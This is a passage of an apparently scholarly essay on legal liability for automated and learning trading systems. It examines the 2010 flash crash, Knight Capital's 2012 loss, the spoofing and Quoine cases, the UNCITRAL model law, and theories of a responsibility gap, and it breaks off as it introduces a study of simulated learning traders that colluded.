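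Shares took longer to recover, because many dealers had withdrawn their normal offers. For some shares, the only offers left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes before. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08 p.m.

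The staffs compared the sale with an earlier one of similar size by the same seller. In the earlier sale, the seller had combined manual trading with several programs and had taken account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May. A price limit would have largely replaced a trader at the screen by stopping the program from selling when the price dropped too far. The person who chose the settings could have set a limit before the sale began but did not.

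### The argument over what caused the flash crash

CME Group (2010), the company that runs the Chicago exchange, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and was too small to have caused the crash. Waddell & Reed's orders made up less than 9 per cent of volume while the program ran, and less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. The program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

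The regulators' figures are consistent with this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained to be sold after the low point. The dispute is over how to interpret the percentages. If high-frequency firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, total volume overstates real buying, and a steady seller with a small share of volume could still overwhelm the buyers who meant to keep their contracts. The regulators' staffs noted that no trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. CME Group had a reason to defend its own customer and market, but its objection does show that the program could not have caused the crash alone.

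The public mainly suspected high-frequency trading firms of causing the crash. Using CFTC records that identified the account behind each trade, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that these firms did not cause it but made it worse. In ordinary trading, such a firm often buys or sells the last few contracts available at one price just before the price moves, which slightly speeds up the movement. When everyone was selling, this practice used up the remaining offers to buy. The researchers preferred short automatic trading pauses to a tax or a ban, because firms would pass the cost of a tax on to slower investors.

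Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the market where a price is low and sell in another, so a large seller in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers everywhere. The paper's evidence suggests that this arbitrage broke down, which left the seller with only the buyers in one market. Menkveld and Yueshen reported in INSEAD Knowledge that prices had drifted apart between markets just before the crash, and that the shares for which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. Their explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since the failure of arbitrage would explain why a sale that the market could normally have absorbed had such a large effect.

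In 2015 the American government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had allegedly placed large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders as well as the completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had almost no connection with later price movements. They thought he was not a "but for" cause of the crash, since it would probably have happened anyway. Even if it would not have happened without him, they argued, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. They found that the regulators' explanation fitted the data, though they were less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later, and the recovery began just after the late reports started to be labelled as late.

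A court that applied the "but for" test to any of these parties could not be sure of the answer, because nobody can rerun the afternoon with one trader removed. Foreseeability again depends on how broadly one describes the harm. A seller who sets no price limit can foresee that it may push the price down and get a poor deal, but it could hardly have foreseen that Accenture shares would trade at one cent.

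### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure of Knight Capital two years later is much less open to dispute, because one company made the mistakes and bore most of the loss. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

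Knight used a program called SMARS to carry out customers' orders. It received a "parent" order, such as one to buy 5,000 shares, and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought them all. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally signaled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

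In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the code in stages to the eight servers that ran SMARS but missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

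The service opened on 1 August. Between about 8.01 that morning and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

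Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. It was collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That made matters worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and now started there too.

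When Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute of trading. At that rate, even a team that found the fault and disconnected SMARS within ten minutes would have lost about $102 million. The actual loss in the first ten minutes may have been lower, because the mistaken repair probably sped up the later trading.

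An automatic stop would have cost Knight much less. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working block at the $2 million limit would have triggered almost at once.

Human approval, on the other hand, would have done little good. A trader could easily have read all 212 customer orders that morning, but she would have approved them because nothing was wrong with them. The fault arose later, when SMARS split them into 1,500 child orders a second, too many for anyone to read. A simple automatic comparison of the shares customers had ordered with the shares SMARS was buying would have caught the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having one. The SEC also found that a second person checking the eight servers could have prevented the episode.

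The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the company had already lost, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It called the violations wilful, which in American securities law requires only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The company was at fault because it lacked controls that would have limited the damage from this kind of malfunction, and the SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight foresaw the return of Power Peg. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems had similar weaknesses.

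### Limits on the system in place of approval for each trade

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. According to an SEC (2013) press release, Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves, trade for customers or let customers send orders under the broker's name. These brokers must have pre-trade controls against orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, have a plainly wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule does not require a person to approve any order, but brokers must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year.

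The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. This makes a named person responsible for the system as a whole, although nobody is responsible for any single trade. The certification is only as reliable as the review behind it, and the review that Knight's chief executive relied on had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that it complied, and he did not notice the difference. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls were adequate, and noted the SEC's concern that a firm should be able to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

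The European Union's rules are more detailed. Since January 2018, Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, has required firms that trade by algorithm to make sure their systems are resilient, tested and monitored, operate within suitable limits, and do not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out specific duties under these requirements, several of which address failures much like those at Knight.

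The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. At first the algorithm may trade only within set limits, for example on the number of shares and exchanges. Pre-trade controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and must cap the number of messages the system sends. Another control counts a strategy's runs and switches it off after a set number, until a member of staff turns it back on. Power Peg had lost a very similar counter. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and the firm's system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average.

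The standard also requires a "kill function", which lets the firm cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once. This alone would not have been enough at Knight, because SMARS would have sent new orders. It also cannot undo completed trades. Somebody has to decide to use it, so the firm still needs the kind of procedure that Knight lacked.

Limits on a single firm do less to prevent a crash like the one in May 2010, in which each program did what its owner intended. Waddell & Reed's program sent small orders that would have passed most checks on size. Protection against that kind of failure comes from exchanges, which can pause a market without working out who is responsible. American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares soon after the crash and banned stub quotes later in 2010. In 2013 they began to replace the pauses with a system that also prevents trades outside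 a moving band of prices.

Both sets of rules remain in force in 2026. ESMA's guidance from that year explains how European supervisors should apply Article 17, and Britain kept its own version of the rules when it left the EU. The American futures market has lighter rules, although the flash crash began there. The CFTC proposed detailed requirements for automated trading in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

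Reed and colleagues question whether such rules can cope with more autonomous systems. Regulation generally assumes that a firm can predict the risks it creates and design controls for them, and they expect this assumption to become less and less workable. They also think that supervision after the event does little to manage the risks of autonomous AI. The SEC's order against Knight came more than fourteen months after a failure that lasted 45 minutes. Their first objection is weaker against a simple limit on losses or order size. Such a limit blocks an order whatever the reason behind it, so it should work as well on a trading program that learns as on one that follows fixed rules. The objection is stronger where the harm comes from orders that are individually small and correctly priced, because a firm can't set a limit on a pattern it hasn't thought of.

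## Whose knowledge and intent count when programs trade, 2010 to 2024

Two day traders on the Oslo stock exchange made money from a pricing pattern in a program run by the trading firm Timber Hill, which had not anticipated it. The program bought and sold shares that hardly anyone else traded. When a customer bought shares, it raised its price by the same amount, however few the customer had bought, and when a customer sold shares, it lowered the price. Each trader discovered this independently and exploited it for months. Prosecutors charged them with market manipulation.

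The charge required that someone had been misled, but no person at Timber Hill had taken part in the trades. Over the following decade, courts in other countries also had to decide whose knowledge or intent counted when programs traded.

### The day traders and Timber Hill's robot

Suppose the program offers shares at 10 kroner and raises its price by 0.10 after every purchase. A trader buys 10,000 shares at 10 kroner, then makes four purchases of 100 shares each, at 10.10, 10.20, 10.30 and 10.40, spending 104,100 kroner in total. If the program will buy at 10.40, he can sell all 10,400 shares back to it for 108,160 kroner, a profit of about 4,000. The small purchases served only to move the price. The real traders did this repeatedly, and sometimes in reverse, until an alarm at the exchange led to a halt in trading. Timber Hill then corrected the program.

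Norwegian law prohibited trades that gave misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that held a price at an artificial level. Pedersen's *The Case of the Stupid Robot* compares how three levels of court applied it. The Oslo District Court convicted both traders in 2010. It treated Timber Hill's program as a passive tool and found that the traders had caused the price changes, because they knew how the program would respond and wanted that response. The defence argued that Timber Hill had set the new prices, and that the court should treat the program like a human trader, who would have learned from the mistake. The judges replied that the men were accused of misleading the market, not of misleading Timber Hill.

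Pedersen finds this reasoning inconsistent. If the program was only a tool, nobody could deceive it, yet the traders could mislead the market only by first misleading the program. Almost nobody traded the shares, and no one produced evidence that the wider market in them had been affected.

The Court of Appeal reheard the case and acquitted the traders. It agreed that they had acted intentionally and had caused the price changes, but it stressed that every trade was real. The traders had bought and sold the stated number of shares at the stated price, and the program had failed to process that information correctly because it ignored volume. A witness from Timber Hill disclosed that the firm employed people to watch and adjust its programs. They had missed these trades, probably because the sums were small.

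The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2012 by three votes to two. Judge Webster, for the majority, accepted that the price changes were artificial and that the conduct fitted the words of the statute, but thought it should go unpunished. She reasoned that a firm that replaces traders with programs expects the savings to outweigh occasional losses to clever opponents, and she was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to how a program trades. She added that the small purchases might have fooled a person too, since a person could not have seen that they all came from one trader. Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought a human opponent would soon have stopped. He believed the traders had acted dishonestly and should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator.

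The courts agreed on what the two men knew and wanted, but disagreed about who should bear the cost of a program's predictable mistakes. Pedersen argues that the answer depended on whether the judges saw the program as a tool or as a trader, but this explains the conviction better than the final acquittal. As he acknowledges, the Supreme Court also treated the program as a tool, one that belonged to Timber Hill. The majority left the loss with the firm because it had chosen the program, employed people to supervise it and could correct it internally.

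### The programmer who was asked for a decoy

Unlike the Oslo traders, who wanted their orders to go through, the American futures trader Michael Coscia placed large orders that he did not want anyone to accept. This is called spoofing, a specific offence under American law. Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) gives the statutory definition: "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution."

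Coscia commissioned a program that placed small and large orders on opposite sides of the market at the same time. If he wanted to sell ten contracts at slightly above the current price, for example, the program could offer the ten while bidding for several hundred. Other traders and their programs would respond to the apparent demand by raising their prices. Once somebody bought the ten contracts, the program would cancel the large bids. It could then do the same in reverse to buy the contracts back cheaply.

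Cancelling an order is legal, and high-speed traders do it constantly. Whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the appeal court's distinction that a lawful trader cancels in response to something that happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to be filled. No person approved Coscia's orders one by one, so the prosecution had to prove his intention from what he had done beforehand.

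The government's most direct evidence against Coscia came from Jeremiah Park, who had designed the trading program. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction and sentence in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

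LexBlog summarises the court's other evidence. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, when the small orders were filled, or when any one of the large orders was filled. The last condition is the most revealing, because a person who wants to buy several hundred contracts does not usually withdraw as soon as somebody sells him some. Coscia's trading record also suggested that he did not want the large orders filled. He filled only 0.08 per cent of them on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and on another exchange he accounted for 96 per cent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures.

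The prosecution would still have had a case without Park's testimony. The Seventh Circuit accepts circumstantial proof of intent because direct proof is seldom available, and it thought the cancellation conditions clearly showed an intent to cancel. But prosecutors could not have shown from the code alone who wanted those conditions or why. Coscia could have said that he had asked for a fast program that limited his exposure, and that Park had chosen how to do that. Park's testimony made that explanation very hard to believe.

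A program that learned to trade by trial and error might leave a prosecutor with much less evidence. If training had led it to place large, short-lived orders because they were profitable, nobody would have given an instruction to build a decoy, and there might be no readable cancellation rule either. The trading record would remain, but it would show what the program did, not what its owner intended. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee bases his account of intent on this difficulty. The prosecution would probably have to show that somebody had noticed the pattern and let it continue.

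### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal found no bad purpose behind B2C2's trading program, though the trades it made were absurd. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also the main dealer there, responsible for about 98 per cent of the trades by firms that stood ready to both buy and sell. B2C2 was a smaller dealer on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written almost all of the program.

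On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its dealing program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because somebody had switched off the warning setting. Over the next six days customers used up the existing orders, and Quoine did not replace them.

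Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated the cost of buying the ether back from the orders available. On the night of 19 April, so few orders were left that the estimate became enormous. The software flagged the two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, without checking whether they could afford it. It spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

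B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few to calculate a price, it would have stopped, so Boonen had given it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high figure, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The program regularly sent out orders at the fallback price, and other traders ignored them because better offers were available, but that night there were no better offers.

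In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309.25 ether at or just under 10 bitcoin each and received about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market price, the same ether would have sold for about 12.4 bitcoin. B2C2 gained the difference, roughly 3,080 bitcoin, because of a forgotten software change at another company.

Boonen saw the trades the next morning and e-mailed Quoine at 6.15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", asking it to call urgently. Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website a month earlier, reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice had not become part of the contract.

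Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades themselves were invalid because of a mistake. A mistake by one side does not normally undo a contract, but if a seller quotes a price per pound when it means a price per piece, a buyer who realises this cannot hold the seller to it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court may also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, provided that it behaved unconscionably. Either way, the court had to decide what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 had learned of the trades until after they were made.

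### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They began with how the contracts were formed. For this they drew on an English case about automated insurance sales, which had relied on Lord Denning's account of the car park ticket machine. A contract was formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though nobody yet knew of the contract or its terms.

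Quoine wanted the court to ask whether the parties would have agreed to each trade if they had met on a trading floor just before it. The majority called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. It held that the court should look at the programmer, Boonen, whose decisions had produced the offer. The court would ask whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever buy ether at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

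The trial judge considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The appeal court extended the period up to the moment of the contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* also notes. If Boonen had noticed on 17 April that Quoine's orders were disappearing and left his program running in the hope of a windfall, he therefore could not have defended himself by saying his intentions were innocent when he wrote the code.

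Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, academic critics of the trial judgment, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. If the law required such knowledge, anyone who traded by program would be immune from the rules on mistake. The majority answered that the programmer need only have a type of mistake in mind. Someone who sets absurd prices to profit from customers' software failures meets this test, even without knowing whose software will fail or when.

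On the evidence, Boonen had not done this. The trial judge accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might come about. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that Boonen's alarmed e-mail showed only what he knew afterwards, and that a man whose trap had worked would not have reacted that way.

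The majority also found no mistake about a term of the contracts. Both programs had worked as their designers intended and had produced the contract price. Pulsar and Tomita's mistake was about whether Quoine's exchange would function properly.

The majority stated its test only for deterministic programs, and its reasoning depends on that limit. Everything such a program does follows from its programmer's rules, so a court can trace the offer of ether at 10 bitcoin back to the fallback price and ask Boonen why he put it there. With a learning system, there may be no programmer who chose the price, because the program has developed its own response. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own", and the appeal judges did not try to settle how the law should treat them.

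### Mance and the trader who sees the trades next morning

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that there had been no mistake about a term in the usual sense, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades under equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Any such trader would have recognised a serious malfunction, and Boonen did so within hours.

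Mance objected mainly that the programmer test ignored the circumstances of the trade. In an ordinary case, a court asks whether a buyer who knew the market would have realised that the price was a mistake. Under the majority's approach, Quoine had to show that Boonen believed in advance that *every* trade at 10 bitcoin would involve a mistake. Boonen could answer that some extraordinary event might make the price genuine, even though no such event had occurred. Mance thought people used computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and had not agreed to accept the results when the machines had plainly gone wrong.

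Mance also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter. The same trades could have followed without anyone being at fault if a mouse had eaten through the cable that supplied Quoine's prices, and he thought courts should be able to undo them. He would have refused to cancel a trade if that would harm someone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody had argued that those sales prevented a reversal.

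The best argument for the majority is that traders need to know whether a completed trade is final. A dealer's program may resell what it has bought within seconds, which is unsafe if a court may later undo the purchase because the price was too good to be true. Prices in a crisis can look like errors until the reason for them emerges. Arguably, B2C2 should also not have to give up its gain to rescue Quoine, which had far more control over the failure than anyone else. Quoine had failed to update its program, switched off the warning, omitted a check on its customers' funds and left a cancellation clause out of its contract.

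Mance's best argument is that finality should not require an absurd result when everyone can see the error and correct it without harming anyone. The majority's test also gives a programmer some reason not to think too hard about how an extreme price might be accepted. Boonen won partly because he had not considered the question. The majority left room for what a programmer ought to have known, but under equity such knowledge helps the other side only if there was also unconscionable conduct.

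Mance's approach seems easy enough to apply to a trade at 250 times the market price. It would be much harder to apply at twice the market price, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. But it has the advantage of working for any kind of program, because a court can examine the trade and the market without having to find the decision that produced the price.

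B2C2 won, but was left to claim damages instead of getting the bitcoin back. The price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that the judge thought an order to return it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The appeal court overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust, but this did not affect B2C2's right to be paid under the contract.

### K1 and what its seller promised

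An investor who loses money through a program can sometimes avoid these questions by suing over what the seller said about it. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager, agreed to trade for a company belonging to the Hong Kong investor Li Kin-kan, using a system called K1. The system scanned news and social media to gauge investors' mood, predicted movements in American share-index futures and sent orders to a broker. Li let it manage about $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own and the rest borrowed. On one day in February 2018 it lost more than $20 million, about 8 per cent of Li's own stake.

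Li's company stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued it in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do, partly by showing Li simulations with impressive returns. Tyndaris denied misleading him and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

To win on this basis, Li's company had to prove that people at Tyndaris had made false statements about the system and that Li had relied on those statements. Those people could testify about what they had tested, what they knew and what they told him. The company did not have to explain why K1 placed a particular order, or show that anyone could have foreseen it. The court never ruled on the allegations, because the parties reportedly settled before trial.

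The approach would not have helped Pulsar, because B2C2 had promised it nothing. It also gives little help to a customer whose supplier made only modest claims, or whose contract excludes reliance on anything said beforehand.

### The United Nations model law and unexpected actions

By the time of these disputes, American statutes on electronic agents had long recognised contracts made between programs. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed model law for other countries to enact. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, recommended that all states consider the model law.

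The model law, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who controlled the system's settings and who benefited from what it did.

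The drafters also considered a rule on that person's state of mind, under which a court might consider how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. This was close to the approach in *Quoine*. They decided against it because national laws differ so much in how they treat knowledge and intention, and left judges to decide which facts matter in each case.

They did include an optional rule on unexpected actions, article 8. A party may not rely on an action by the other side's system if both the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other side did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude it. The rule covers programming errors and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

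The rule might have produced either outcome in *Quoine*. The action would be the automatic purchase of ether for Pulsar and Tomita. Pulsar and Tomita could probably meet the first condition, since one of Pulsar's founders testified that the firm had never contemplated trades so far from the market price. The second condition depends on when a court assesses B2C2's knowledge, which article 8 does not specify. At midnight nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades, but by 6.15 the next morning Boonen knew that something had gone badly wrong. If the court assesses knowledge at the time B2C2 tries to enforce the trades, the result is close to Mance's. B2C2 could also argue that the exchange's term making filled orders irreversible was an agreement to exclude the rule.

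Article 8 is optional, so a state can adopt the rest of the model law without it. Some drafters thought the article unnecessary, and even undesirable if it interfered with basic principles of national contract law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in August 2025 that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the model law into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms, and that an external study was due in 2026.

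## Learning systems and the foreseeability of harm, 1996 to 2026

The Singapore judges in *Quoine* could ask what Maxime Boonen knew, because he had written the rule that produced B2C2's price. A learning system contains few rules written by a person. Its designer chooses a goal, the information the system receives and the actions it can take, and training produces the rest.

Suppose a fund wants a learning system to trade shares. Its engineers supply years of past prices and a list of possible orders, and they score each attempt by the profit it makes. At first the system places orders more or less at random. After each attempt, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that profitable orders become more likely in similar conditions. After enough adjustments the system may trade very well, but its strategy is spread across thousands or millions of numbers that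 no engineer chose. If the system starts placing large orders and cancelling them, no single line of code specifies that behavior.

Engineers who don't know what strategy their system will find may have little idea what kind of harm to anticipate. This complicates negligence claims as well as claims that depend on intent. Since the 1990s, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed about whether this leaves some victims with nobody to sue.

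### The responsibility gap

Curtis Karnow, a Californian lawyer who later became a judge, raised the problem in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). The paper considers networks in which many programs by different programmers pass work to one another and change as they run. If such a network caused harm, Karnow argued, a court could not sensibly single out one program as the legal cause, let alone one programmer, because nobody could have foreseen how the programs would combine. He proposed that developers submit their programs to a "Turing Registry", which would test them, estimate the risk and charge a matching premium. The scheme would work only if the risk could be estimated. The registry would pay victims whenever a certified program was involved, without requiring proof of causation or fault.

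According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When an ordinary machine causes harm, either the manufacturer built it badly or the operator ignored the manual. But if a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must then give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is to blame for some of what they do. This is mainly an argument about blame, and it is less convincing about liability, since the law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault.

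David Vladeck, an American law professor, relied on that difference in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which is mostly about driverless cars. He expected existing product liability law to handle most accidents, because investigators would usually find a defect. He recommended strict liability for the few accidents that nobody could explain, because the victim has done nothing wrong, the companies can spread the cost through their prices, and both sides avoid paying experts to look for a cause they may never find. Vladeck also thought that a predictable rule might be better for innovation than an uncertain one. If it was unclear which company's part had failed, the manufacturer and its suppliers could share the cost.

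Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) dealt with people who take advice from AI, such as doctors. A system can help a doctor by detecting patterns she can't see, but then she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, there is little point in having it, and if she always follows it, she will sometimes injure a patient. Selbst doubted that courts could easily find her negligent, and he feared that patients would bear the loss. If he is right, putting a person in charge of each decision does not close the gap in liability when that person can't judge the machine's advice.

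### Bathaee's trading system

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a learning system that appears to break the law. A designer builds it from deep neural networks, which store what they have learned across thousands of connected units. The designer gives it share prices, business news and access to a Twitter account, with the sole goal of maximising profit. Within months it makes money consistently. It places many orders and quickly withdraws some of them, and it has begun to retweet news articles before and after it trades. The designer can't tell what part either behaviour plays in the strategy.

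Then the price of a share that the system often trades collapses within seconds, and the system profits. Investors sue for fraud, alleging that the withdrawn orders were a sham and that the retweets spread false statements. American securities law requires them to prove a guilty state of mind, and the designer replies that he had none. He asked for profit, which is lawful, and he was surprised that the system used Twitter this way.

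The investors have little evidence to answer him with. Michael Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy, but nobody asked for one here. The investors could point out that the designer never prohibited sham orders, but Bathaee thinks this shows negligence at most. An expert cannot recover the strategy by examining the system, either. Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if nobody can find out even which information most affects its decisions, and a weak one if tests can roughly rank that information by importance. Such a ranking might show that certain tweets influence the system, but not whether the system uses them to move prices.

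Bathaee finds the same difficulty where a legal test depends on a person's reasons. In another of his examples, a bank uses AI to value the houses behind the mortgages it sells to investors. American courts treat a valuation as an opinion, and one way to prove an opinion false is to show that the speaker did not believe it. A bank that has tested its system carefully can truthfully say that it believed the valuations, however wrong they were.

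Bathaee concludes that if a court asks whether the creator of such a system intended its effects, "there will almost never be any liability." That seems too strong even for his own example, in which the designer had noticed the withdrawn orders and the retweets before the crash. He accepts in a footnote that a trader who sees frequent cancellations, suspects spoofing and does nothing may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. His argument is much stronger when such behaviour first appears than after it has continued for months.

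### Supervision, transparency and the decision to deploy

Bathaee's remedy is to vary the legal test according to how closely people supervised the system and how well they could understand it. He sets this out in a table with four parts:

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply. | Using a system without understanding it counts as evidence of the user's intent, and of what harm the user could foresee. |
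| **Less supervision** | Courts relax the tests of intent and causation, and ask whether the owner was careless, as an employer can be in supervising staff. | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the system's opacity. |

The trading system falls in the bottom right-hand part of the table. Bathaee writes that the "sole question" for an autonomous, unsupervised black box is whether deploying it at all was reasonable. If it was not, the creator or user is liable for the effects, even without having foreseen or intended them. The court examines the decision to deploy the system, made by a person who knew that nobody understood it and nobody would be watching it. The court no longer has to work out why the system sent a particular tweet.

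In the table the owner bears the risk, but under the text an owner who acted reasonably may owe nothing. Bathaee partly resolves this difference by tying the standard to the danger. Where a failure could easily spread to other people, as in surgery or a "highly interconnected market", he would make the creator or user liable for whatever the system does, which he admits amounts to strict liability. In safer settings he would hold them liable only if they were careless. Share trading is an interconnected market, so the designer in his example would probably have to pay, although Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule.

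Bathaee would also change the test of foreseeability. The court would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of letting a black box act alone, rather than whether anyone could have foreseen that particular harm. He calls this a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability". Taken literally, this test would exclude very little, since people can conceive of almost any harm from a system they don't understand. Liability would then depend mainly on whether the decision to deploy the system was reasonable, which he offers no way to measure.

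Bathaee expects supervised systems to cause few difficulties because a person makes the final decision. Selbst's doctor is a problem for this view, because a person who can't tell good advice from bad adds little. It also seems harsh to treat her reliance on the system as evidence of bad intent when the hospital gave it to her and told her to use it.

### Simulated traders that learned to collude

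Bathaee's example was invented, but economists have since tested part of it in a simulated market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave learning programs profit as their only goal and observed the strategies the programs found.

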